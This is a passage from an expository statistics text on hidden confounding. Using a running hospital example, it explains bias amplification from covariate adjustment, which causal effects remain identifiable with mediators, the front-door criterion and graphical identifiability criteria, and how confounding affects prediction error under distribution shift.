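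Subtracting the estimated age term changes the covariance by −a times the estimated coefficient. If both biases are positive, adjustment therefore does harm exactly when the estimated effect of age is negative. A hospital that is sure age makes people more breathless should not adjust if its regression gives a negative effect.

Steiner and Kim state the condition in terms of |kh|/|ac|, the ratio of the hidden bias to the measured bias. If the two biases have the same sign, adjustment makes the estimate worse when this ratio exceeds (1 − a²)/a². For a = 0.6 the threshold is 1.78, well above the ratio of 0.5 in the example. For a = 0.9 it is only 0.23, so adjusting for a confounder that causes four fifths of the bias could still fail to improve the estimate.

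If the biases have opposite signs, the threshold is much lower, at (1 − a²)/(2 − a²), or 0.39 for a = 0.6. This threshold is never above one half, so adjusting for the measured confounder makes things worse whenever the hidden bias is more than half the size of the measured one, however weak the measured confounder's link to the disease. In the table, the ratio of hidden to measured bias is 0.33 for k = −0.2, where adjustment reduces the error slightly, from 0.20 to 0.16. The ratio is 0.83 for k = −0.5, where adjustment makes the error much larger.

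Adjusting for a badly measured confounder can leave less bias than adjusting for a well measured one. Suppose the measured confounder were lifetime smoking instead of age, with the same coefficients, and only 75% of the variance in recorded smoking reflected real differences. For k = 0.3, Steiner and Kim's formula gives a bias of 0.308, compared with 0.234 under perfect measurement. For k = −0.5, it gives −0.240, compared with −0.391. Adjusting for the noisy record amplifies the remaining bias less. It also removes less of smoking's own bias, which helps when k = −0.5 because that bias offsets the trait's.

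### Where amplification fails

The factor 1/(1 − a²) comes from linear equations. Ding and colleagues study the effect beyond them, for a treatment that people either receive or do not, such as having the disease or not in the hospital example. They prove that adjusting for an instrument increases the bias when two conditions hold. First, the instrument and the hidden confounder both make the disease more likely, and the hidden confounder also raises the outcome. Second, among people with the same disease status, the average outcome does not rise with the instrument. The second condition reflects the collider effect again. Among sick people, those whose age explains their illness tend to have less of the trait, and so less of its effect on breathing.

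The second condition follows from the first, apart from a technical requirement, if the instrument and the hidden confounder don't interact, meaning that their effects on the probability of disease either add or multiply. If they do interact, the second condition can fail. In one of the paper's examples, the probability of disease is 10% if neither factor is present, 40% if either one is, and 50% if both are. The true effect on the outcome is 0.0150, and adjusting brings the estimate only slightly closer to it, from 0.0173 to 0.0172.

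To see how common such exceptions are, Ding and colleagues drew a million sets of probabilities uniformly at random for a model with only yes-or-no variables. Adjusting for the instrument increased the bias in about 68% of them. This percentage describes the space of possible models, so it should not be read as the share of real studies in which adjustment increases the bias.

These results are also of limited use for a variable like age, which affects breathlessness directly. Ding and colleagues extend their theorem to that case, but the absence of an interaction no longer guarantees the second condition. The analyst would need to know roughly how large the direct effect is, and hidden confounding biases the estimate of that effect.

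Pearl gives a different kind of exception, in which the trait's effect on breathlessness depends on severity. Say that the trait matters more in advanced disease, so that its coefficient is 0.3 for a patient of average severity and rises by 0.15 with each standard deviation of severity, and that age acts only through the disease. For patients of average severity the unadjusted bias is still 0.15. The bias after conditioning on age now depends on the patient's age:

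(0.15 − 0.045C)/0.64

It is 0.234 at the average age, as before, and 0.305 for patients one standard deviation younger. For patients two standard deviations older it is 0.094, less than if the hospital had ignored age. Pearl also constructs a case where conditioning on an instrument creates bias where there was none, but notes that a small change to the equations would remove the bias.

Chaibub Neto's method fits a straight line whatever the shape of the true relationship, and part of the bias formula holds for any such fit. *Causal Simulation Experiments* (Stokes, Steele and Shrier, 2020) shows that the denominator of the bias is always the variance of the treatment left after a linear regression on the measured variables. The hospital can compute this variance from its own records by regressing severity on age. This gives it the factor by which the adjustment multiplies kh, but not kh itself.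 If the measured confounder has a curved effect on the outcome and the analyst fits a line, the misfit adds a separate bias with the same denominator.

Two real examples in Ding and colleagues suggest that the amount of bias amplification varies a lot. In a study of small third-grade classes and reading scores, adjusting for the instrument moved the estimate from 6.00 to 2.97, further from the standard instrumental-variable estimate of 8.73. The standard errors were between 1.3 and 2.0, so this is suggestive at best. In a study of schooling and family size, the estimates without and with adjustment were 1.77 and 1.76, and the instrumental-variable estimate was 2.47. Ding and colleagues recommend running the analysis both ways and worrying about amplification only if the answers differ. If the instrument is valid, though, the second study shows that the two analyses can agree and both be wrong.

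### What residualisation leaves

Residualisation regresses breathlessness on age alone. Since the trait is unrelated to age, the hidden confounder does not disturb this regression, which still returns c + ab = 0.74. The residualised feature is therefore

X_r = b(Y − aC) + kH + (error in X)

and its covariance with severity is b(1 − a²) + kh. Here the hidden bias is not amplified. It is simply added to the covariance that Chaibub Neto derived for the case with every confounder measured.

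In the running example, residualisation gives 0.256 + 0.15 = 0.406, almost exactly the true 0.40, but only because two errors happen to nearly cancel. It discards 0.144 of the disease's real effect and gains 0.15 from the trait. With k = −0.5, both errors lower the estimate and the result is 0.006, so the close match in the running example does not show that residualisation is the better method when a confounder is hidden.

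The residualised covariance is always 1 − a² times the causality-aware one, with or without a hidden confounder. Chaibub Neto's second theorem, that the causality-aware covariance is at least as large in absolute value for every feature, therefore still holds. The larger covariance was a reason to prefer the causality-aware features when it consisted entirely of the disease's effect, but with a hidden confounder, part of it is the trait's effect.

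### Several features and several confounders

When there are many features, the method adjusts each one separately, and each has its own bias. The factors h and 1/(1 − a²) are the same for every feature, and only k differs. If the trait does not affect a feature, that feature's coefficients for severity and age are both correct.

However, k includes the trait's indirect effects through other features. In the earlier example, breathlessness shortened the distance patients could walk, with a coefficient of −0.5. If the trait directly affects only breathlessness, it still affects walking distance indirectly, with k = −0.15. The regression then estimates the disease's effect on walking distance as −0.417, but the true effect is −0.3.

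Several hidden confounders that are unrelated to one another and to age add a bias equal to the sum of their products kh, divided by the same 1 − a². These products can cancel, so a second trait with h = 0.3 and k = −0.5 would exactly offset the first, and the regression would return the correct 0.4 and 0.5. But the adjusted scores would still contain both traits, and the biases would cancel only where both traits were as common as in the training data.

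With several measured confounders, a² is the share of the variance in severity that they jointly explain. Adjusting for another variable may block a confounding path, but it also raises the factor that multiplies the bias from confounders that remain hidden.

One might hope that a measured confounder would help more if it were correlated with the hidden one, since it would then act as a partial substitute. Sometimes it does. Steiner and Kim's formula for the remaining bias, when the two have a correlation of ρ, is

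kh(1 − ρ²)/(1 − (a + hρ)²)

If age and the trait had a correlation of 0.2, the numerator would fall from 0.15 to 0.144. The denominator would fall more, from 0.64 to 0.51, because age would also reflect some of the trait's effect and so predict severity better. The bias would therefore rise from 0.234 to 0.282. With a correlation of −0.2, the bias would instead fall to 0.192.

Stokes and colleagues constructed a more extreme case. Ten measured variables together explained 90% of the variance of the hidden confounder, and each also affected the treatment. The true effect was 0.7. The average bias had a magnitude of 0.43 without adjustment and 0.73 after adjusting for all ten variables, enough to wipe out the effect. The adjusted estimate was further from the truth in 4,990 of 5,000 simulated datasets, and nearly 65% of the adjusted estimates had the wrong sign. They chose the coefficients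 to make the point, so the example shows only what is possible.

Adjusting for a proxy, a measured variable that is a noisy reading of the hidden confounder, still leaves some bias. Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, show that this bias grows with the ratio of the proxy's regression coefficient in predicting the exposure to the exposure's leftover variance. Their example is smoking, with the poverty index in American health surveys as a proxy for socioeconomic status. The index was barely related to smoking in 1971–74 and clearly related to it in 2015–16, while the leftover variance hardly changed. They conclude that estimates of smoking's effect on lung cancer from recent data are more sensitive to hidden confounding.

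The direction of that finding is plausible, but its size is hard to believe. For men, the coefficient grew more than 600-fold in magnitude, from −0.0001 to −0.064, while the C-statistic, which measures how well all the covariates together predict smoking (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose only from 0.61 to about 0.70. If the two surveys scaled the index differently, that could explain much of the jump.

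### Why more records do not help

The formulas above describe what the regression converges to as the number of patients grows, so more data narrows the confidence interval without removing the bias. In the running example, the estimated effect of severity has a standard error of about 0.055 with 100 patients, and a 95% confidence interval would typically run from about 0.53 to 0.74. With 10,000 patients, the standard error is about 0.0055 and the interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.65. Both intervals exclude the true value, 0.40.

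The bias comes from identification, in the sense explained earlier, not from estimation, and a small sample can hide it. *Bias amplification in the g-computation algorithm for time-varying treatments* reports simulations in which people could receive a treatment at two points in time and an unmeasured confounder affected the results. Adjusting for an instrument generally increased the bias. This was clear with 10,000 or 200,000 simulated people but less clear with 500 because of random error.

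## Which causal effects can still be identified

Ignoring age for now, suppose that severity and breathlessness have a correlation of 0.55. One model that fits has b = 0.55 and no hidden confounder, and another has b = 0.40 and an inherited trait that contributes the remaining kh = 0.15. As in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, no number of records can distinguish these models.

The data also put no limit on b. Even b = −1 fits, with h = 0.95 and k = 1.63. Recording age does not help. In the running example, the regression gave 0.634 for severity and 0.359 for age, and a model with those two values and no trait fits the records as well as the true model.

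If the hospital has also recorded a mediator such as fitness, some effects may become identifiable despite the trait, depending on which variables the trait affects.

### Three claims about identification

Chaibub Neto discusses identification in a supplement. If the analyst has measured every confounder and every mediator, a least-squares regression of the feature on the response, the confounders and the mediators identifies both the direct and the indirect effects. With enough records, the regression also reveals which variables act on the feature directly, because the coefficients on all the others go to zero. (A hidden confounder spoils this too. With kh = 0.15 and age left out, severity gets a coefficient of 0.15 even if the disease has no direct effect at all.)

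If the confounders are observed but the mediators are not, the total effect can still be identified, because a regression that leaves out a mediator such as fitness counts the effect through it as part of the disease's effect. However, the analyst cannot split the total into direct and indirect effects.

The third claim is that if some confounders are hidden, none of the three effects is identifiable, even when the mediators are measured. Chaibub Neto gives diagrams for this claim but no derivation, and whether the claim holds depends on where the hidden confounder acts.

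### Where the hidden confounder acts

Let f be the trait's effect on the mediator, and let M measure loss of fitness, so that higher values are worse. Leaving age out, the equations are

Y = hH + (error in Y)

M = pY + fH + (error in M)

X = bY + qM + kH + (error in X)

Adding age to every regression would change the size of the biases below but not which effects are identifiable. In a numerical example with b = 0.4, p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, the direct effect is 0.40, the indirect effect is 0.20 and the total effect is 0.60. Where the trait acts, its strengths are h = 0.5, f = 0.4 and k = 0.3. The hospital regresses M on Y to estimate p, and X on Y and M to estimate b and q.

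Suppose first that the trait affects severity and breathlessness but not fitness (f = 0). Among equally ill patients, the trait then has no relation to fitness, so the best linear prediction of H from Y and M is simply hY. Writing r for the remainder gives

X = (b + kh)Y + qM + (kr + error in X)

The regression gives the correct q, and the regression of M on Y gives the correct p, so the indirect effect pq is identifiable. The direct effect b is not identifiable because it appears only in the sum b + kh, so the total effect, which includes b, is not identifiable either.

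If the hidden trait affects severity and fitness but has no direct effect on breathlessness (k = 0), it does not appear in the equation for X. Regressing X on Y and M then gives b = 0.4 and q = 0.4, so the direct effect is identifiable. However, regressing M on Y gives p + fh = 0.7, and the data cannot be used to separate p from fh. The indirect and total effects are therefore not identifiable unless q = 0, in which case the indirect effect is zero whatever the value of p.

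The trait might instead affect fitness and breathlessness but not severity (h = 0). It is then not a confounder of Y and X, since it does not influence Y, but Chaibub Neto also warns about hidden common causes of this kind. Severity is now unrelated to the trait, so regressing X on Y alone gives the correct total effect, 0.60. Adding fitness to the regression causes trouble, because fitness is a collider between severity and the trait. The coefficients become

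b − pfk/(1 − p²) = 0.32 for severity

q + fk/(1 − p²) = 0.56 for fitness

The estimated direct effect is 0.08 too low and the estimated indirect effect, 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28, is 0.08 too high, so their sum is still correct.

When the trait affects all three variables, none of the three effects is identifiable. This follows from the diagrams above, each of which is a special case of this one with f, k or h equal to zero. If the data cannot determine an effect even when we know that one arrow is missing, they cannot determine it without that knowledge. The direct effect is not identifiable when f = 0 or h = 0, the indirect effect when k = 0 or h = 0, and the total effect when f = 0 or k = 0.

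The table gives the values that the regressions converge to and whether each effect is identifiable.

| The hidden trait affects | Direct effect (true value 0.40) | Indirect effect (true value 0.20) | Total effect (true value 0.60) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.40, identifiable | 0.20, identifiable | 0.60, identifiable |
| Y and X only | 0.55, not identifiable | 0.20, identifiable | 0.75, not identifiable |
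| Y and M only | 0.40, identifiable | 0.28, not identifiable | 0.68, not identifiable |
| M and X only | 0.32, not identifiable | 0.28, not identifiable | 0.60, identifiable |
| Y, M and X | 0.43, not identifiable | 0.40, not identifiable | 0.83, not identifiable |

Chaibub Neto's third claim is therefore correct for hidden confounders that affect all three variables. The paper's general diagram allows such confounders, since it has arrows from them to the response, the mediators and the features. The claim is too strong when a hidden confounder affects only two of the variables. The supplement's remark that hidden confounders involving the mediator make both p and q unidentifiable is too strong for the same reason. A confounder that affects only Y and M leaves q identifiable, and one that affects only M and X leaves p identifiable, though the product pq is unidentifiable in both cases.

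Which adjusted features the hospital can trust depends on which variables the trait affects. If the trait affects only severity and fitness, the direct-effect feature X − cC − qM does not contain the trait. If the trait affects only fitness and breathlessness, the total-effect feature has the correct covariance with severity but contains the trait as noise. If the trait affects only severity and breathlessness, the indirect effect can still be identified, but the hospital cannot compute its feature for new patients. The hospital could instead predict from fitness itself after subtracting age's effect on it, g. This gives M − gC = pY + (error in M), a symptom free of both confounders.

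All of this assumes that the hospital knows which row of the table applies, but it cannot work that out from its records of Y, M and X. A model with no hidden trait can reproduce any set of correlations among three variables, and so can the other models in the table. The hospital needs medical knowledge to determine which arrow is missing, for instance that a gene acts only in the airways and so cannot affect muscle.

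### The front-door criterion

The derivations above assume linear effects. Without that assumption, the best-known result for a hidden common cause of Y and X is Pearl's front-door criterion (1995). It identifies the total effect from a mediator under three conditions: every directed path from the cause to the outcome goes through the mediator, no back-door path from the cause to the mediator is open, and the cause blocks every back-door path from the mediator to the outcome. In the linear model, this is the second row of the table with b = 0, where the total effect is pq.

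Pearl illustrated the front-door criterion with smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, where a hidden genetic predisposition affects both smoking and cancer. Breum, Rytgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional*, describe the usual objections that smoking may cause cancer other than through tar, and that whatever predisposes people to smoke may also affect the tar. They attribute the method's limited use mainly to such doubts. In the hospital, the criterion would require that lung disease makes people breathless only by making them unfit, which is hard to believe.

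The front-door formula requires every directed path from cause to outcome to pass through the mediator, and this condition cannot be relaxed. In *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, Wu and Robeva (2026) prove that if any directed path bypasses the mediator, the formula gives the wrong total effect for some distributions. Their proof uses an extreme case in which none of the effect passes through the mediator and the mediator is unrelated to every other variable. The formula then returns the ordinary average of the outcome, as if the cause had no effect. The other two conditions can be relaxed, and Wu and Robeva prove that the formula holds under a weaker set.

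Fulcher, Shpitser and colleagues (2017), in *Robust inference on population indirect causal effects*, allow the bypass and change the quantity to be estimated. Their population intervention indirect effect compares two averages. One is the average breathlessness in the population as it is. The other is the average if each patient's fitness took the value it would have had at some reference severity y*, while the patient's actual severity stayed as it was. The first average comes straight from the records, and the second is

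Σ P(M = m | Y = y*, C = c) × E(X | Y = y, M = m, C = c) × P(Y = y | C = c) × P(C = c)

where the sum runs over all values of m, y and c. This is Pearl's front-door formula, but the result now has a different meaning.

A small example without age shows how it works. Half the people in a population have the disease, and 60% of the ill are unfit, against 20% of the healthy. The average breathlessness scores are:

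| | Fit | Unfit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | 1 | 2 |
| Ill | 4 | 6 |

The population average is 3.2. The second average uses "healthy" as the reference. Averaging over disease status within each level of fitness gives 2.5 for fit people and 4 for unfit people. Weighting these by how common fitness is among the healthy gives 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.8, so the indirect effect is 3.2 − 2.8 = 0.4 points. Ill people score 4.0 points higher than healthy people on average, and the trait could cause any part of that gap that does not come from fitness.

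The more familiar natural indirect effect is not identifiable here. It is defined by setting everyone's severity to the same level, including people who would not normally be that ill and who carry the trait less often, and the records do not show such people at that severity. Fulcher and colleagues' population intervention effect leaves all patients at their own severity, so the trait stays as common at each severity as it is in the data. In the linear model this distinction does not matter, and the population intervention effect is pq times the difference between average severity and y*.

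Besides consistency, the standard conditions for identifying natural effects rule out hidden common causes of exposure and mediator, of mediator and outcome, and of exposure and outcome. Fulcher and colleagues allow hidden common causes of exposure and outcome, so the direct and total effects still can't be identified, as in the linear table. They also require that every level of fitness occurs at every severity and age, and that every severity occurs at every age. They credit Vansteelandt and VanderWeele (2012) with a complementary result about effects among exposed people when a hidden confounder links the exposure to the mediator.

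The approach is most convincing when somebody controls the mediator. Fulcher and colleagues study a maternal health programme in Tanzania, where the exposure is a woman's pregnancy risk, the mediator is the amount a health worker recommends saving for the delivery, and the outcome is what she saves. If the programme's rules determine the recommendation, a hidden trait can have little influence on it. Nobody sets patients' fitness by rule, so the hospital would have to argue that the trait does not affect fitness.

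### The dispute over the cross-world assumption

One of Fulcher and colleagues' assumptions is stronger than it looks. Among patients of the same age whose actual severity is y, the breathlessness a patient would have at severity y and fitness m must be independent of the fitness the same patient would have at a different severity y*. Statisticians call this a cross-world assumption because it relates what would happen to one person under two incompatible conditions.

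Bai, Cui and Sun (2025), in *Proximal Inference for Indirect and Intervening Effects in Population Interventions*, point out that no experiment could test this assumption, even in principle, and that it is stronger than assuming the mediator and outcome have no hidden common causes. They also cite Wen and others (2024), who observed that Pearl's original front-door criterion does not need it. The newer result is therefore not quite a generalisation of that criterion, since it drops one assumption and adds another.

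The dispute has no practical consequence in the linear model, because a unit of lost fitness adds q to a patient's breathlessness at any severity. When disease and fitness interact, however, it matters which patients would have been fitter had they been healthy. In the example above, being unfit adds 2 points for the ill and 1 for the healthy. If the ill people who would have been fit without the disease are unusually sensitive to losing fitness, the figure of 0.4 is too low.

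Wen and others avoid the assumption by asking about a different intervention. In their example, chronic pain may lead to opioid prescriptions and so to higher mortality. Nobody can set a patient's pain to a chosen level, but a doctor can disregard the pain when prescribing. The doctor's perception of the pain is an intervening variable. In the data it always equals the pain itself, but one can imagine changing it separately, and the same front-door formula gives the effect of doing so.

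For the hospital, the intervening variable might be advice to rest, if doctors give it to every patient with the disease and to nobody else. The formula would then estimate how average breathlessness would change if doctors stopped giving the advice. This assumes that the disease reduces fitness only through the advice, and that the advice affects breathlessness only through fitness. Both assumptions are strong, but they are preferable to the cross-world assumption because a trial that randomised the advice could check them. The trait still must not affect fitness.

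Bai and colleagues remove that restriction as well. They identify the indirect effect even when a hidden confounder affects the exposure, the mediator and the outcome, as in the last row of the linear table. This requires additional data on two kinds of proxy for the confounder, but only for confounders that directly affect the mediator. A second hidden variable that affects only the exposure and the outcome does not prevent identification, for the same reason as in the second row.

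A single diagram of Y, M and X cannot represent feedback over several visits, where disease reduces fitness and poor fitness may then worsen the disease. Sjölander and Bellocco extended the front-door formula to repeated exposures and mediators in 2013. Breum and colleagues show that when the exposure also has direct effects, the extended formula gives an indirect effect under either a cross-world or an intervening-variable assumption. They also provide estimators for many mediators at once. The trait still must not affect the mediator at any visit.

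### When the disease causes a confounder

The cross-world assumption also fails if severity causes a variable that affects both fitness and breathlessness. Low mood is a plausible example. The disease depresses patients, and depressed patients exercise less and feel more breathless at the same level of fitness.

Suppose severity has an effect of 0.5 on low mood, and low mood has an effect of 0.3 on loss of fitness and 0.2 on breathlessness. The other coefficients stay as they were (b = 0.4, p = 0.5, q = 0.4), and there is no inherited trait. The effect that passes through fitness is now 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.26. The remaining effect is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50, for a total of 0.76.

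If the hospital has not recorded mood, mood is a hidden common cause of M and X. The regressions then give the correct total effect, but they wrongly estimate the indirect effect at 0.31 and the direct effect at 0.45.

Even if the hospital has recorded mood, the back-door criterion rules out treating it as another confounder like age, as it did for fitness. If mood were treated this way, the causality-aware adjustment for the total effect would subtract everything that reaches breathlessness through mood, including the part that the disease caused. The adjusted feature would then have a covariance of 0.60 with severity instead of 0.76.

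The remedy is to treat mood as a second mediator. Chaibub Neto's method allows mediators to affect one another, so it can separate the effect that bypasses both mood and fitness (0.40) from the effect that passes through at least one of them (0.36). In a linear model, the analyst can also recover the 0.26 that passes through fitness by multiplying coefficients along the paths.

Outside linear models, this last step fails even with perfect records of mood. To calculate how breathless an ill patient would be with the fitness they would have had if healthy, the analyst needs to know both the patient's mood when ill, which affects breathlessness, and their mood if healthy, which would have determined that fitness. Nobody observes both for the same person. In a linear model, the relationship between the two moods does not matter because the effects add up. The same remedy works for Fulcher and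 colleagues' method, since their mediator can consist of several variables, but the method then gives the joint effect through mood and fitness.

### Graphical criteria for linear models

With more variables, working out by hand which coefficients are identifiable soon becomes impractical. Several graphical criteria do it for linear models, and the case where the trait affects only severity and breathlessness shows the idea behind them. Replace the trait with a double-headed arrow, Y ↔ X, which means that the errors in Y and X may be correlated. Every pair of variables without such an arrow has uncorrelated errors, and so provides an equation:

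Cov(Y, M − pY) = 0

Cov(M − pY, X − bY − qM) = 0

The first equation gives p. In the second, b drops out because M − pY is uncorrelated with Y, which leaves

q = Cov(M − pY, X) / Cov(M − pY, M)

With the numbers used above, Cov(X, Y) = 0.75 and Cov(X, M) = 0.675, so q = (0.675 − 0.5 × 0.75)/0.75 = 0.4, which is the correct value. No equation is left to determine b.

*Half-Trek Criterion for Generic Identifiability of Linear Structural Equation Models* (Foygel, Draisma and Drton, 2012) gives a way to check from the diagram alone whether there are enough usable equations. Each variable needs as many helper variables as it has single-headed arrows pointing at it. A helper cannot be the variable itself or share a double-headed arrow with it. From each helper, a half-trek must lead to a different one of the variable's direct causes. A half-trek is a route that follows arrows forwards, except that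 its first step may be along a double-headed arrow. A helper that is itself a direct cause needs no steps. The half-treks must not run into one another, and there must be an order for solving for the variables that avoids circular dependence.

In the example, fitness has one incoming arrow, from severity, and severity can serve as its helper. Breathlessness has two, from severity and fitness, but severity cannot serve as a helper here because it shares the trait with breathlessness. That leaves one helper for two arrows, so the criterion is not met. Deleting the direct arrow Y → X gives the front-door diagram again, where one helper is enough and every coefficient is identifiable.

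Foygel and colleagues also give a simple test for failure. If the single- and double-headed arrows together outnumber the pairs of variables, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the same data. The example has three single-headed arrows and one double-headed arrow but only three pairs, so the test confirms that something is unidentifiable, though it does not show what. The main criterion considers all the arrows into a variable together, so it does not certify q as identifiable, even though the equations above determine it.

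These criteria establish identifiability for almost all values of the coefficients. Foygel and colleagues illustrate an exception with cigarette taxes, which affect birth weight only through smoking. The effect of smoking on birth weight is then a ratio of two covariances, which is undefined if taxes have no effect on smoking. For some other diagrams, exactly two sets of coefficients fit the data, so the effect is not identifiable but is narrowed to two candidates.

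Double-headed arrows lose information when one trait affects many variables. If the trait affects Y, M and X, the diagram needs three of them, as though each pair had its own hidden cause. The covariances created by a single trait are proportional to one another, and *Half-Trek Criterion for Identifiability of Latent Variable Models* (Barber, Drton and colleagues, 2022) uses this to identify more effects.

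To see how, give the hospital two more variables. One is a second mediator, weight gain (M₂), which has no causal link with fitness. The other, P, is a recorded variable that depends on the trait and on nothing else in the diagram. M − pY consists of the trait's contribution to fitness plus an unrelated error, and P also consists of the trait's contribution plus an unrelated error. Any other variable that is related to both must therefore be related to them in the same ratio, whether that variable is severity or weight gain:

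Cov(Y, M − pY) / Cov(Y, P) = Cov(M₂, M − pY) / Cov(M₂, P)

Suppose severity affects weight gain by 0.3, and the trait affects weight gain by 0.5 and P by 0.6. The equation is then (0.7 − p)/0.3 = (0.535 − 0.55p)/0.39, which gives p = 0.5. An ordinary regression of M on Y would give 0.7. The method assumes that a single hidden variable is behind all these correlations. If a second trait had a different pattern of effects, the proportionality would fail, and the equation would still have a solution but it would be wrong.

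The criterion of Barber and colleagues identifies the effects of severity on both mediators in this diagram but is inconclusive about the three arrows into breathlessness. Hochsprung, Sturma and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Direct Causal Effects in Latent Factor Models*, analyse a diagram of the same shape. Household size takes the place of severity, appliances and heated floor area are the mediators, energy consumption is the outcome, socioeconomic status is the hidden variable and the value of the household's car is P. Their criterion identifies all five effects. It can identify the effect for one arrow at a time, even when the effects of other direct causes are still unknown, much as b dropped out of the equation for q.

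So the last row of the linear table, where nothing is identifiable, applies to a dataset with only Y, M and X. Five variables give 15 variances and covariances, exactly as many as the model's unknowns (five effects, five strengths of the trait and five error variances). Replacing the trait with double-headed arrows would have given 15 arrows, ten double-headed and five single-headed, for only ten pairs of variables.

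Merging can also mislead in the other direction. Barber and colleagues show that a diagram with double-headed arrows can count as identifiable even when the model with an explicit hidden variable is not. The definition only requires identifiability for "almost all" coefficients, and the exceptions may be precisely the ones that a single trait produces. An analyst who believes that one trait is responsible should therefore draw it explicitly.

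In principle, computer algebra can settle identifiability for any linear diagram, but the known methods can take doubly exponential time in the number of variables. The graphical criteria are faster but sometimes inconclusive. Hochsprung and colleagues' combined algorithm settled significantly more diagrams in their experiments than Barber and colleagues' criterion did. Other work from 2023 to 2025 extends these methods to hidden variables that affect one another and to time series.

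## What hidden confounding does to prediction error

A hospital that only wants good predictions may not mind that the disease's effect on breathlessness is unidentifiable. How much the hidden trait matters depends on where the hospital will use the model. If the new patients resemble those in the records, the association that the trait creates helps predict severity, and removing it makes the predictions worse. But if the link between the trait and severity might change, the same association can mislead. Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Control Functions*, observe that hidden confounding is well studied as a problem for estimating effects but much less so for prediction under shifting distributions.

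### Patients like those in the training data

Suppose the hospital in the running example fits three linear models, each predicting severity from one version of the breathlessness score. The first uses the raw score X, the second uses the adjusted score X − 0.359C, and the third uses the ideal score, bY plus the error in X, which the hospital could compute only if it had recorded the trait. For new patients from the same population, the expected squared errors are 0.278, 0.326 and 0.467, respectively. Guessing the average severity would give 1.

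The raw score predicts severity best because it reflects age, the trait and the disease, which are all informative about severity. Even a model given age and the trait as extra inputs would only lower the error to 0.270. Adjusting for age removes some of the information about severity, and the ideal score leaves out more.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes how a model can improve its accuracy on a fixed population by using any predictive correlation, including unstable ones. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) formalizes this for anticausal classification. The most accurate predictor for the training population generally depends on a nuisance variable, such as the patient's sex, even among cases with the same label, so a model without that dependence is less accurate on that population.

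Confounding does not always reduce prediction error. If the trait dulls the sensation of breathlessness (k = −0.5), it partly masks the disease's effect. The raw score then has an error of 0.798, compared with 0.652 for the ideal score. The adjusted score has an error of 1.000 because adjusting for age leaves it with almost no association with severity.

### The error formula

The raw and adjusted scores have the same form:

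X* = bY + dC + kH + (error in X)

For the raw score d is c = 0.5, and for the adjusted score it is the remnant of age, akh/(1 − a²) = 0.141. The ideal score has neither the C term nor the H term. The error of a linear model with slope β is still Var(Y) + β²Var(X*) − 2β Cov(X*, Y), evaluated in the new population. Writing σ² for the error variance of X,

Cov(X*, Y) = b Var(Y) + d Cov(C, Y) + k Cov(H, Y)

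Var(X*) = b²Var(Y) + d²Var(C) + k²Var(H) + σ² + 2bd Cov(C, Y) + 2bk Cov(H, Y) + 2dk Cov(C, H)

The error contains the terms −2βk(1 − βb)Cov(H, Y) and −2βd(1 − βb)Cov(C, Y). If the hospital had measured every confounder, both terms would be zero after adjustment, which is the stability that Chaibub Neto's method is designed to provide. A hidden trait makes both non-zero, because the adjusted score still contains the trait and some of the age effect.

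In the running example, both models' errors rise when Cov(H, Y) or Cov(C, Y) falls. A drop of 0.1 in Cov(H, Y) adds 0.034 to the raw model's error and 0.037 to the adjusted model's. The same drop in Cov(C, Y) adds 0.056 to the raw model's error and 0.017 to the adjusted model's.

### Three populations

The table applies the formula to the training population and two others. In all three, severity has variance 1, age and the trait are independent, and the same mechanism produces breathlessness. The models keep their trained slopes, which are 0.85 for the raw score, 1.06 for the adjusted score and 1.33 for the ideal score.

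| Population | Unadjusted | Adjusted for age | Ideal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as training | 0.278 | 0.326 | 0.467 |
| Trait–severity correlation is −0.5 instead of 0.5 | 0.614 | 0.693 | 0.467 |
| Age–severity correlation is −0.6 instead of 0.6 | 0.951 | 0.532 | 0.467 |

The trait–severity correlation might reverse in a region that screens for the trait and treats carriers early, leaving them less ill than other people. Both available models would then do much worse, because carriers are still more breathless and the models still predict more severe disease in breathless people. Adjusting for age does not prevent this, because both scores contain the trait with the same coefficient of 0.3.

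The adjusted model does worse than the unadjusted one here. Its error starts 0.049 higher because it no longer uses the association with age, which still holds in this region. It also has a steeper slope, because subtracting the age term cut the score's variance from 1 to 0.60 but its covariance with severity only from 0.85 to 0.63. Each standard deviation of the trait therefore raises predicted severity by 0.32, compared with 0.26 in the unadjusted model, which adds another 0.030 to the gap.

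Refitting the slopes on labelled patients from the region would barely help, reducing the errors from 0.614 to 0.602 and from 0.693 to 0.687. Most of the loss comes from the score itself, in which the trait now counteracts the disease's signal.

The age–severity correlation might reverse where a vaccination programme protects older people from the disease. The unadjusted model treats older patients' extra breathlessness as a sign of disease and does hardly better than guessing. The adjusted model still uses the part of age's effect that adjustment failed to remove, but its error rises by only 0.21 instead of 0.67. If every confounder had been measured, its error would not have risen.

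If both correlations reversed, the errors would be 1.287 without adjustment and 0.899 with it. The ideal model's error stays at 0.467 throughout, because its score contains neither age nor the trait.

### Other kinds of shift

How the correlation between age and severity changes also matters. Suppose the disease process is the same as in training, but a new clinic admits patients based only on their age and severity, the kind of selection Chaibub Neto's stability argument addresses. Among patients of a given age and severity, the trait is as common as in the training data, so the regression of breathlessness on severity and age still holds, even though its coefficients are not causal effects.

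The adjusted model's error therefore stays at 0.326 even if the age–severity correlation reaches −0.6 (with both variances still 1 and normally distributed training data), while the unadjusted model's error rises to 0.615. In the formula, selection also changes Var(H), Cov(H, Y) and Cov(C, H), and these changes cancel. The adjusted model also has a lower error than the ideal one, so a hidden confounder can bias the estimated effect without harming predictions.

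A theorem of Makar and D'Amour covers the equivalent case for classifiers. If predictions are independent of the nuisance variable among cases with the same label, the error cannot change when only the nuisance variable's distribution within each label changes. The adjusted score meets this condition for age in the training data, because the regression leaves a residual unrelated to age. But the theorem also requires the distribution of the features, given the label and the nuisance variable, to stay the same. The vaccination programme breaks this requirement because it changes how common the trait is among patients of a given age and severity. A clinic that admits people by family history would also break it.

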